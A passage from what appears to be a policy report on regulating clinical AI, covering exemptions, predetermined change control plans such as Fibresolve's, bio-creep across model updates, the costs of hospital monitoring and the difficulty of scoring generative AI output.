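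The exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can see the reasons for the software's advice will catch its mistakes. The prescribing experiment by Khanna and colleagues casts doubt on this, since written explanations did not protect medical students from wrong advice. Exempt software may therefore need monitoring as much as some regulated devices.

Epic's original sepsis model also reached hospitals without FDA authorisation, so conditions attached to authorisation would not have applied to it.

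Hospitals also build their own models, and rules designed for manufacturers don't fit easily when a hospital never sells what it builds. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of US hospitals used AI. Solaiman argues that hospitals around the world deploy AI without a coherent framework and that most have no internal committee to assess it.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should write rules specifically for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than treat it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. These centres are well placed to monitor their own models because they have the code, the patients' records and the specialists who supply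 reference labels. But they would also be judging their own work, so the rules would need some form of outside check.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a health institution may make a device for its own patients without the usual certification if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, and the institution must review its experience with the device and correct problems.

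In Britain, the MHRA does not regulate common administrative software intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN. Other products count as devices, but their manufacturers place them in the lowest-risk class themselves, with no outside review. The National Commission thinks some of these need more oversight before use.

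A tool meant only to record conversations may also become a medical device if it begins to suggest diagnoses, even if its label stays the same. In the Airlock's TORTUS case study, about 39% of real-world notes contained signs of output outside the product's intended purpose when its safeguards were off, compared with 20% when they were on. Regulators would learn that a product had become a medical device only if somebody monitored products that the law currently treats as outside their remit.

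### The duties compared

| Duty | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers report serious harm | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Manufacturers keep a surveillance plan for each device | Draft guidance; the FDA can order studies under Section 522 | Binding | Binding |
| Manufacturers monitor AI performance specifically | Draft guidance | Binding from August 2028 (AI Act, Article 72) | Recommended by the National Commission |
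| Manufacturers measure accuracy at a set interval, on a minimum number of cases | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Manufacturers declare accuracy metrics to users | Binding for some types, such as triage software | Binding from August 2028 (AI Act, Article 15) | No general AI-specific duty |
| Manufacturers report calibration, coverage or deferral results | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
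| Hospitals monitor the AI they use | No general duty; they must report deaths and serious injuries | Binding from August 2028 (AI Act, Article 26) | Shared responsibility recommended by the National Commission |
| Clinical AI with lighter duties or none | Some decision-support software; unclear for hospital-built models | Devices made and used within one institution | Some transcription and summary tools; self-declared low-risk devices |

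## How does medical-device law handle model updates?

Monitoring finds problems, and fixing them often means changing the model. But regulators authorise a particular version of a product. A US manufacturer that retrains its model may need a new authorisation before hospitals can use the new version, unless the FDA agreed to the change in advance. The EU and Britain are developing similar arrangements more slowly.

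*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) argues that slow and expensive reapproval kept obsolete models in use for too long. It cites a finding that only 2% of AI devices authorised by the FDA reported an update with new data. The true share may be higher, because an update that needs no submission may leave no public record.

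Retraining also carries risks. A company may no longer have its original scans, for example because privacy law limited how long it could keep them. If it trains only on new scans, the model can lose its ability to handle the old kind, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An updated bleed detector might do better on one hospital's new scanner but worse on the older machine another hospital still uses. Updates therefore need some check, and the debate is about who should do it and when.

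### Locked models and models that learn

Solaiman points out that device rules have typically covered locked models, which always give the same output for the same input. A locked model can still become less accurate over time, as the four unchanged models in Kopanitsa's study did.

A periodically updated model is locked between releases. The manufacturer collects new cases, retrains the model, tests it and sends the new version to hospitals, perhaps once a year. Somebody can stop the update at any of these steps.

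Other models change automatically during use as they learn from new cases. Unless the software tests each new version before switching to it, a faulty version may be used on patients. Monitoring is also harder, because a fall in accuracy could come from a change in the patients or from the learning itself.

The FDA's policy on planned changes covers both manual and automatic updates, according to *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the agency's document by the consultancy Innolitics. China is stricter. Zhang and colleagues report that developers there must lock a self-learning model once it is on sale and get approval before updating it.

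### When a change needs a new US submission

Most US clinical AI reaches the market through the "substantially equivalent" route, called a 510(k) after a section of the law. Devices in the highest risk class generally need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

The two routes differ in which changes require a new submission. A company with a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company with premarket approval generally needs a supplement to that approval for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

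The company that makes a 510(k) device is the first to judge whether a change is minor. If it decides the change is minor, it records its reasons and releases the update without asking the FDA. A fix that only closes a security hole usually counts as minor.

Retraining is harder to classify because it can change millions of numbers inside the network while the intended use and the display stay the same. Suppose retraining raises a bleed detector's sensitivity from 88% to 90%. Among 1,000 bleeds, the new version might catch 40 that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one caught. If those 20 were mostly large bleeds, the update could harm patients despite the higher sensitivity.

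### From a discussion paper to a statute

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed an alternative for AI. A company would describe its planned changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applied for authorisation, and the agency would review the plan and the product together.

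The 2019 proposal tied this freedom to monitoring. According to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, developers would be accountable for how their systems performed in real use and would keep the FDA informed about changes in performance and inputs.

Congress put predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into law in December 2022, as Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak model authorised by promising to improve it later.

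According to FDA slides, the agency may also require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. The FDA could use the performance requirements to demand that an updated model still be well calibrated, but only plan by plan and only for companies that chose to submit one. The FDA can therefore ask a manufacturer to link updates to monitoring, but not every manufacturer has a duty to do so.

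The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, and submitting a plan is optional.

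An authorised plan, however, has legal force. If a retrained model misses a performance target in the plan, the company cannot release it under that plan. If the company departs from the plan, the device is generally considered legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

The FDA also wants plans to cover only a "limited number" of changes, according to Baumhardt (2025) in *Small Change*. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company could plan to retrain its bleed detector on scans from new machines, but would need a new submission for it to detect strokes caused by blocked arteries.

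### What a plan contains: the case of Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. Doctors use its result as one piece of evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a surgical biopsy. It reached the market in 2024 through the "De Novo" route, which is for devices with no equivalent on sale. *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes the new device type FDA created for it.

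*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update under Fibresolve's plan. The paper attributes the plan to the 2024 authorisation, but the FDA database lists it under a separate clearance in November 2025, for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)".

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, sets out each change and the performance the company expects from it. Version 1 of Fibresolve used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath in. If the breathing test is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

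In the second part, the modification protocol, the company explains how it will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It also sets the pass marks in advance. For Fibresolve, no patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior", meaning here that the company could rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points in either measure.

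The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also covers how the changes interact and their cumulative effects, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Guide for AI/ML Software as a Medical Device* (2026), a vendor's guide. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not describe this part of Fibresolve's plan. An obvious new risk is that someone enters the breathing result incorrectly, which the fallback does not address because it only handles missing results.

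IMVARIA tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original authorisation study, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the software did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The gains could easily be chance, but version 2 only had to avoid being much worse than version 1, and it passed. With the same random variation, a version that found four fewer patients than version 1 would probably have passed too. The update also did not fix a known weakness in detecting disease among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, for whom both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8%.

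This is a reasonable way to compare two versions, but it leaves out much of what the proposal asks for. The comparison used yes-or-no results, so it could not show whether either version's confidence was reliable. Doctors treated the test patients between 2005 and 2018, so the result is weak evidence about patients today. The company could also test versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same 300 people, and it would then tend to release versions that happened to suit them, even if it never trained on their data.

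### Few devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to using PCCPs are still unidentified.

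One barrier may be that a company must know its future changes well enough to set pass marks for them before it has sold the product. Another may be the legal risk of departing from a plan, which a company without one does not face. Some companies may also expect most of their updates to be minor enough to need no submission.

Outsiders often can't see what the FDA agreed to. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on the principles of such plans, the agency recommends that public summaries list the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how the company will inform users. Of the authorised plans, 90% reported a list of changes and 83% reported a testing protocol, so for about one device in six, a hospital could not find out from the public record how the company would test an update.

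### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether to examine the product again. The wait can be long. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of 35 notified bodies in one survey offered audits within a year. Much of the backlog came from older products that needed new certificates under the regulation, so waits may have shortened since then.

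The AI Act is closer to the American approach. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product must pass before sale, after any "substantial modification". It exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment. The exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, but planned changes to a model that the provider retrains by hand should also be exempt, because the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not planned for in the first assessment.

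*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two problems. First, the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A company might write "annual retraining on new scans", or it might name the hospitals that will supply the scans and the sensitivity the new version must reach. Second, the Act's term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation, so a planned update could be exempt under one law and still need the notified body's attention under the other.

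The Act may even discourage updates. Its high-risk duties will generally not apply to devices already on sale when the duties take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A manufacturer with an ageing model could therefore avoid the duties by not updating it.

### Britain and Japan

Under British law, the rules for an update also depend on whether the change is significant. The MHRA describes the guidance on this as fragmented and dated, and approved bodies, the British counterparts of notified bodies, often decide case by case. For example, the developer of PANProfiler, the software that reads slides of bowel cancer, improved its training data and model. Version 1.1 performed better than version 1.0 and had the same intended purpose and risk class, but existing guidance did not make clear whether the update was a significant change.

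The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its risk. The MHRA gives the example of DeepX AI, the skin-lesion tool. If a hospital stopped asking clinicians to confirm the software's results, the model would stay the same, but its mistakes could reach patients directly.

Britain had no formal rules on PCCPs during the AI Airlock's second phase, and participants saw this as a significant barrier. Draft regulations published in 2026 would introduce such rules, but only for products that an approved body oversees. The lowest-risk devices and general laboratory tests, including PANProfiler, would not be covered.

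Japan has had a scheme for pre-agreed changes, known as IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator approves a plan of changes, and the manufacturer then notifies the regulator of each one instead of applying for a new approval. This gives the regulator a record of every update, which a US plan does not automatically provide.

### Many small losses

Suppose a plan allows an update to lose no more than 2 points of sensitivity compared with the previous version. A bleed detector starts at 90%, and each of ten updates loses one point:

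| Update | Sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point lower, allowed | 1 point lower, allowed |
| 2 | 88% | 1 point lower, allowed | 2 points lower, allowed |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point lower, allowed | 3 points lower, blocked |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point lower, allowed | 10 points lower, blocked |

Every update passes the first test, but the tenth version misses twice as many bleeds as the original. At Emory, this would mean about 314 more missed bleeds a year.

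"Bio-creep" is a gradual decline in quality over a series of approvals, because each new product may be slightly worse than the one before it. The term comes from drug trials, and Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon applied it to medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals. Rules that limited this rate still approved most of the useful updates. The patient population stayed the same in these simulations, so bio-creep can make a product worse even without drift.

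A model can get worse over successive updates without any developer intending it. A company that tries many versions will sometimes get a lucky test result for one that is slightly worse than the current one, and the next update is then compared with the worse version.

The main remedy is to compare each update with the original version, as IMVARIA did. For a first update, the original is also the previous version, so the choice between them matters only from the second update onwards. A stricter rule would compare each update with the best version so far. If the comparison is with the original, a product that had improved from 90% to 95% could fall back to 90% and still pass.

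A strict margin takes many cases to check. If two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 5% of bleeds, the number of confirmed bleeds that a manufacturer needs for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.05 / margin².

That comes to about 30 bleeds for a 10-point margin, 125 for 5 points and 770 for 2 points. Emory's scanners would record 770 bleeds in about three months, but a company working on a rare disease might never collect that many. Wide margins like Fibresolve's are easier to meet but leave the most room for bio-creep.

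The choice of test patients also matters. If new scanners have cut the original version's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, an update with 81% would beat the original on today's patients but still miss nearly twice as many bleeds as the regulator first accepted. Testing only on old scans could block an update that reaches 88% on today's scanners because it does worse on scans from machines hospitals no longer use. A sound plan would therefore test updates on current patients, both comparing them with the original and requiring a fixed minimum sensitivity, such as 85%.

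US law partly guards against the same problem between products. If a rival company claims that its device is equivalent to one with a PCCP, it must compare its device with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA clears the changed version in a later submission, rivals can compare their devices with that version. Small losses could then add up from one product to the next.

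### Why updating and monitoring depend on each other

A drift alarm is of limited use if the repair must wait months. The FDA took 130 days to clear Fibresolve's 2025 submission, from 30 June to 7 November. If a bleed detector at Emory fell from 90% to 80% sensitivity, it would miss about six more bleeds a week, or roughly 110 during a review of that length. In the meantime, the hospital could switch the software off and lose its benefits, or lower the threshold and get more false alarms. An authorised plan would remove the wait for the FDA, but not the time needed to detect the fall and to retrain and test the model.

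Updating under a plan is also unsafe unless someone measures the model's performance after each release, because a new version can pass its tests on stored cases and still do badly in a particular hospital. Without that check, a plan lets a manufacturer distribute a mistake faster. González and colleagues complain that rules have not defined when a manufacturer should update its model or who should notice that it needs updating.

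Under NHS England's proposed plan for Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, staff would track measures such as how often a summary contains invented content. An update could go ahead only if it met its threshold on the same measures. The MHRA also wants plans to include a way to return to the previous version, which is only possible if the manufacturer keeps that version ready to run.

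An update can also invalidate uncertainty checks a hospital has already done. The 0.70 cut-off in the earlier conformal prediction example applies to one version's scores. If the next version gives more extreme probabilities, the old cut-off could produce coverage well below the 90% target, so the hospital would have to run the new version on labelled cases and recalculate the cut-off. It would also have to redo its calibration plots and recheck any alert threshold it chose itself.

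To do any of this, the hospital has to know that the model has changed. Among the US devices whose plans explain how the manufacturer will inform users, 70% have plans that rely at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% have plans that include a notice in the software and 30% have plans that include contacting users directly. If a hospital overlooked a revised instruction manual and its control chart then moved because of the update, staff could spend weeks looking for a change in their patients.

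## What would the requirements cost, and who could meet them?

A mandate would bring several recurring costs, including rechecking a model after every update. Accuracy checks can be fairly cheap for common conditions, because clinicians already record the diagnosis for most patients. Checks for rare conditions cost far more. Many small hospitals also have nobody to investigate an alarm.

### What companies, hospitals and clinicians told the FDA

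In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA asked people how they measure AI-enabled devices in ordinary use, what triggers a closer look, and what barriers they face. It received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that commenters disagreed over who should do this work.

Device makers oppose new monitoring rules. AdvaMed, one of their trade associations, told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could undermine both patient safety and innovation. It wants the agency to rely on existing rules for companies' quality systems. AdvaMed's *Artificial Intelligence in Medtech Overview* (2024) claims that more oversight and reporting "provides no added value or new protections for patients" and could raise their costs.

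Companies already have to collect complaints, investigate faults and correct their products, as the Medical Device Manufacturers Association noted in comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A company that does this would gain little from filing the same facts twice, but a gradual fall in sensitivity produces few complaints. The association also suggested that locked models may not need monitoring, although all four that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration.

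Hospitals want clinical AI to be monitored after deployment, but they want vendors to do it. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) holds vendors "responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It suggests that the FDA could require anything from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on a device's risk class. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive.

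The hospital association would leave out decision-support software that falls outside device law. ECRI, a non-profit that investigates device problems, is more worried about that software. It warned in a submission to Congress, reported by 24x7, that wider exemptions could reduce oversight without ensuring that clinicians understand how the software reaches its recommendations. ECRI also sent the FDA its own response in December 2025, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*.

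Clinicians' societies were the most willing to describe monitoring as routine. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) wrote that continuous monitoring for drift "should be standard practice". The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) described comparing a model each month with the same model at other institutions and having people review it every year. According to RAPS, the American College of Radiology had earlier complained that the FDA's draft guidance "encourages, but does not require" monitoring.

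### The price of a reference label

This estimate assumes that a specialist takes three minutes to judge a head scan and costs $200 an hour. To notice a fall in the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, a hospital needs about 253 confirmed bleeds. If a specialist has to read every scan to find them, the cost depends heavily on how common bleeds are. The second row below uses the detector's accuracy at Emory. It assumes that software takes labels from radiologists' existing reports and that the specialist reads only the scans on which the report and the detector disagree.

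| What the specialist reads | 6.5% of scans show the condition | 1% of scans show it |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 3,890 scans, 195 hours, $39,000 | 25,300 scans, 1,265 hours, $253,000 |
| Only disagreements | 140 scans, 7 hours, $1,400 | 700 scans, 35 hours, $7,000 |

The American College of Radiology (2025) recommends combining automated monitoring with expert review. It told the FDA that busy practices cannot monitor AI without automation, but that experts still have to review cases where the software and the radiologist's report conflict. Reviewing only those cases is cheaper, but it can't find a bleed that both the radiologist and the detector missed.

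It also works only when the report contains the answer. The college points out that the radiologist reading a scan often can't confirm a measurement without a lot of manual work, and that risk scores can be confirmed only by following patients. If an expert needed 15 minutes to outline a bleed, outlining 99 would take about 25 hours and cost $5,000, which is affordable once a year but not every week.

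Requiring uncertainty metrics would add little to these costs. Once a hospital has labels and the model's scores, it can calculate a calibration plot or a deferral curve in minutes. Getting manufacturers to release the scores is harder.

### Connections, alarms and retesting

Comparing AI outputs with labels requires a connection that brings both to the same computer. The American College of Radiology lists the obstacles as the burden of integration, the lack of a common format for AI results, and uneven access to health records and outcomes. Technical standards would help, but few practices have adopted them. The connection also needs upkeep because the names of scanners, protocols and types of scan keep changing. But several products can share one connection, so the second costs less to monitor than the first.

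The college already provides software for monitoring AI, and it is active at 2,321 facilities. That count includes facilities that use the software for the college's other programmes, so it doesn't show how many monitor AI.

Staff must then investigate each alarm. RSNA advises checking causes outside the model first, because they are far more common. A new scanner may label its images in a way that the software preparing them for the model doesn't recognise, or a temporary doctor may be using the tool incorrectly. Finding such causes takes imaging technicians and clinicians as well as a statistician. A hospital that ran 20 control charts with the settings described earlier would get about three false alarms a year. If each took 20 staff hours to investigate, the total would be about 60 hours a year, which a large hospital could spare more easily than one with a single IT specialist.

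Retesting may be the least predictable cost. The American College of Radiology describes hospitals introducing a tool in three phases over three to six months: a test on cases with known answers, a limited trial on current patients, and full use. It says new versions require reassessment. If a hospital repeated the whole process for every update to a product updated twice a year, it might never finish testing. Most updates would therefore need a shorter check, such as running the new version on stored local cases.

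### What is known about the total

Published figures for whole models are scarce. In 2022, a team at Stanford reported that auditing two models for reliability and fairness took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. That is about 58 hours per model, or $5,800 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The figure comes from a wealthy academic centre with its own data scientists, and it covers a single audit, not continuous monitoring. A hospital without data scientists might take much longer. Repeat audits should be quicker, because the team would already have its data and code.

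The total cost depends on the number of tools as much as on the cost of each. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports survey results from 2,203 hospitals. Hospitals that used AI for at least one of 16 listed purposes used it for an average of 9.4. One Stanford-style audit for each purpose would take about 540 hours in total, close to a third of a full-time job. But many of the purposes are administrative, such as billing, and a rule on clinical AI would not cover them.

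The cost objection is plausible, but the hospital association, the two radiology societies and AMIA gave the FDA no estimates in hours or dollars. A regulator could reasonably ask for figures before setting a schedule.

### How many hospitals check their AI now?

The best US figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of a national survey. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored at least some of it after introducing it. Only 58% said they did so for all or most of their models, and 18% didn't know.

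The table shows how this differs by type of hospital. The last column appears to use the stricter measure, "all or most models". Critical access hospitals are very small, and usually rural and far from other hospitals.

| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Of those, monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| More than 400 beds | 96% | 65% |
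| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| Critical access | 50% | 47% |

Ownership matters too. Among for-profit hospitals the share was 81%, compared with 48% among government-owned ones.

These answers probably overstate how much continuous monitoring hospitals do. The survey question was about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" and set no minimum, so a single check a month after launch could count. About half of the hospitals did not respond, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this.

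Independent hospitals are much less likely than hospitals in larger systems to use predictive AI, but those that do are less likely to monitor it. On these figures, about 23% of independent hospitals use predictive AI without reporting that they monitor most of it, compared with 33% of hospitals in larger systems. A mandate would therefore create work at many well-resourced hospitals too.

### Would a mandate confine AI to rich hospitals?

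Monitoring has fixed costs, which small hospitals must spread over fewer patients. If the connection and staff cost $50,000 a year, a hospital that does 50,000 head scans pays $1 per scan and one that does 2,000 pays $25. The small hospital also gets less data for the same money. If bleeds were as common there as at Emory, it would need almost two years to collect 253 of them.

A hospital's resources already affect whether it has AI. Richwine and colleagues found that in 2025, hospitals in health systems were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar independent hospitals. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 points more likely to use it than the rest. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and that many have not deployed AI for this reason. The association's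 *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that the technology gap can lead to a gap in care for rural and independent hospitals.

But patients at these hospitals may need the protection most. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* tested S-PATH, a model that predicts which surgical patients will need blood, at 45 US hospitals. Its AUC tended to be higher at hospitals where surgeons did more operations (a correlation of 0.46), and its performance varied more at small hospitals. Chance could explain some of the extra variation at small hospitals, because they have fewer patients, but it doesn't explain why AUC tended to rise with the number of operations.

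However, S-PATH still beat the standard approach at most of the 45 hospitals, so if a small hospital gave up the model because it couldn't afford to monitor it, its patients would more likely lose than gain. But a hospital that used the model without any checks wouldn't find out if it was one of the exceptions. It therefore matters a lot whether each hospital has to do the monitoring itself.

Making manufacturers responsible for monitoring would ease the burden on hospitals, but hospitals would presumably still pay some of the cost. The American Hospital Association says companies have often passed the FDA's application fees on to hospitals through higher prices. If monitoring a product cost $500,000 a year, passing on the full amount would add $1,000 to each hospital's annual bill if 500 hospitals used the product, but $100,000 if only five did, which could lead the maker to discontinue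 it. The requirement would therefore be hardest on small companies and products for rare diseases. The association also asks for training, technical help and possibly grants, which would help hospitals but not small manufacturers.

### The manufacturer has the model and the hospital has the outcomes

Manufacturers know how they trained the model, which version each customer runs and what changed in the last update, while hospitals know which patients turned out to have a bleed and when a scanner was replaced. According to RAPS, Olympus told the FDA that manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints. Logs can show a sudden rise in alerts, but not whether the alerts were right unless the hospital also provides diagnoses.

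The American Hospital Association argues that the "black box" nature of AI makes flaws hard for hospitals to identify. This is only partly true. A hospital can still measure a closed product's sensitivity, but if sensitivity falls, it can't find out why. A workable rule would therefore need to require the manufacturer to supply scores and version numbers and the hospital to supply outcomes.

US privacy rules allow a hospital to give a manufacturer patient information, without asking each patient, for monitoring the safety and effectiveness of the manufacturer's FDA-regulated product. The rules don't require the hospital to share it, and using the data to train the next version is a different purpose. The American College of Radiology says some vendors have agreements with hospitals to use data for training, but a hospital may want payment or refuse.

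Monitoring also needs much less data than training does. In the college's registry, each site removes identifying details on its own computers and sends the AI output, the radiologist's report and technical details of the scan, but not the scan itself. The drawback is that anyone investigating a cluster of errors has to go back to the hospital, because only the hospital can connect the records to patients.

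Negotiating data-sharing contracts could cost more than moving the data. If 20 manufacturers each signed a separate agreement with each of 500 hospitals, there would be 10,000 agreements. A shared registry would reduce that to 520, one for each manufacturer and hospital.

When monitoring is voluntary, liability gives hospitals and manufacturers a reason not to do it, because those that monitor most closely take on the most legal risk. If a hospital's chart shows that sensitivity has fallen to 80% and the hospital keeps using the detector, a patient whose bleed went unnoticed could use the chart in court, whereas a hospital that never measured sensitivity has no such record. A manufacturer that documents a decline may have to correct the product and report the correction to the FDA.

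A mandate would reverse this incentive, because failing to measure would break the law. It might still need to include some legal protection for those who report honestly. US law already keeps certain safety analyses out of court if hospitals prepare them for a recognised patient safety organisation. That protection generally doesn't extend to records the law requires, so it probably wouldn't cover compulsory monitoring reports.

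### Could the FDA handle the reports?

By December 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to AdvaMed. If the maker of each one filed an accuracy report every quarter, the agency would receive more than 5,200 reports a year. At one working day per report, reading them would take about 24 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would need to know enough statistics to distinguish a real decline in accuracy from chance variation, and enough medicine to judge whether the decline mattered.

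Reports directly from hospitals would be harder to manage. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals use AI to help interpret medical images, which implies roughly 2,350 hospitals. If each reported quarterly on five products, the FDA would get 47,000 reports a year for imaging alone, most of them based on too few cases to be informative. Pooled reports from manufacturers or registries would be fewer and more reliable. AMIA supports aggregated reporting, though mainly for learning and comparison. A standard format would also let software sort the reports first, so reviewers would read only the unusual results.

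The American Hospital Association suggests a smaller change, which is to add fields to the FDA's form for reporting problems. The form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, and the new fields would cover the stability of the algorithm and differences between the training data and actual patients. The fields would cost little to add, but hospitals could fill them in only if someone had measured both.

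The American College of Radiology wants participation in a qualified registry to count towards a manufacturer's surveillance commitments. This would reduce the amount of analysis the FDA has to do. The college runs such a registry and would benefit from the rule, so the FDA would have to set the qualifying standards itself.

### What the cost should be compared with

The cost of monitoring should be weighed against the errors it prevents. Emory performed about 48,000 head scans in a year, and the detector's results differed from the radiologists' reports on roughly 1,750 of them. A specialist spending three minutes on each of these could review them all in 88 hours, for about $17,500.

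Suppose the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at the start of a year. If nobody fixed the problem, the detector would miss about 314 more bleeds that year. If monitoring led the hospital to fix it after eight weeks, the detector would flag about 265 of those bleeds, at a cost of $66 each.

That figure is too favourable, because declines this large may be rare and a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If one happens every ten years, the cost rises to $660 per bleed. If radiologists would also have found 95% of the unflagged bleeds, it rises to about $13,000 for each bleed that nobody would otherwise have found. This still seems reasonable for a condition that can kill within hours. The estimate leaves out the benefit of reading urgent scans sooner, but also the cost of the connection and of the staff who investigate alarms. For a condition found in 1% of scans, the cost per case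 would be about five times as high.

The comparison should also include clinicians' time. If checking the detector's result adds ten seconds to each scan, radiologists at a hospital of Emory's size spend 134 hours a year on it. To save as much time as it takes, the 88-hour review would have to let them cut that checking by about two thirds. They probably shouldn't, because the checking catches errors, so the case for monitoring has to rest mainly on benefits to patients.

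A device's mistakes can burden patients in ways that don't appear in a hospital's accounts. Andrea Downing, president of the patients' group the Light Collective, told the FDA that people experience these mistakes as "extra visits, extra tests" and confusion about why their care has changed, MedTech Dive reports. Sensitivity figures don't measure these effects. A hospital could ask a sample of patients about them after false alarms, without needing any new reference labels.

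## Can the same rules cover generative AI?

Both requirements could apply to generative AI, but most of the measurements described so far would have to change. A generative model produces text, images or other content instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. In medicine, it is usually a large language model, which writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. Products built on these models can draft radiology reports, summarise hospital stays or advise patients with chest pain.

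Very few of these products are authorised devices. The Congressional Research Service found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any, although in March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may be using different definitions, because Innolitics says UpDoc talks to patients through a language model but uses a fixed protocol to make decisions. New rules would therefore apply mostly to products not yet on sale. They could also fail to cover many products that hospitals already use, such as tools that draft notes, because the law may not treat these as devices.

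### Why generated text is hard to score

A bleed detector takes one kind of scan and gives one of two results. The law firm summary Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA is concerned that generative products, by contrast, may accept almost any input, perform several subtasks and respond differently to similar requests.

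There may also be no single right answer. Two good doctors would write different summaries of the same hospital stay, so a tester can't simply compare the software's text with a reference label. One solution is to split the text into statements and check each one, but the accuracy rate then depends on whether it is calculated per statement or per summary. If 98% of statements are correct, errors are independent and each summary contains ten statements, only about 82% of summaries are free of errors (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either figure, and neither would reflect omissions, such as an allergy missing from the summary.

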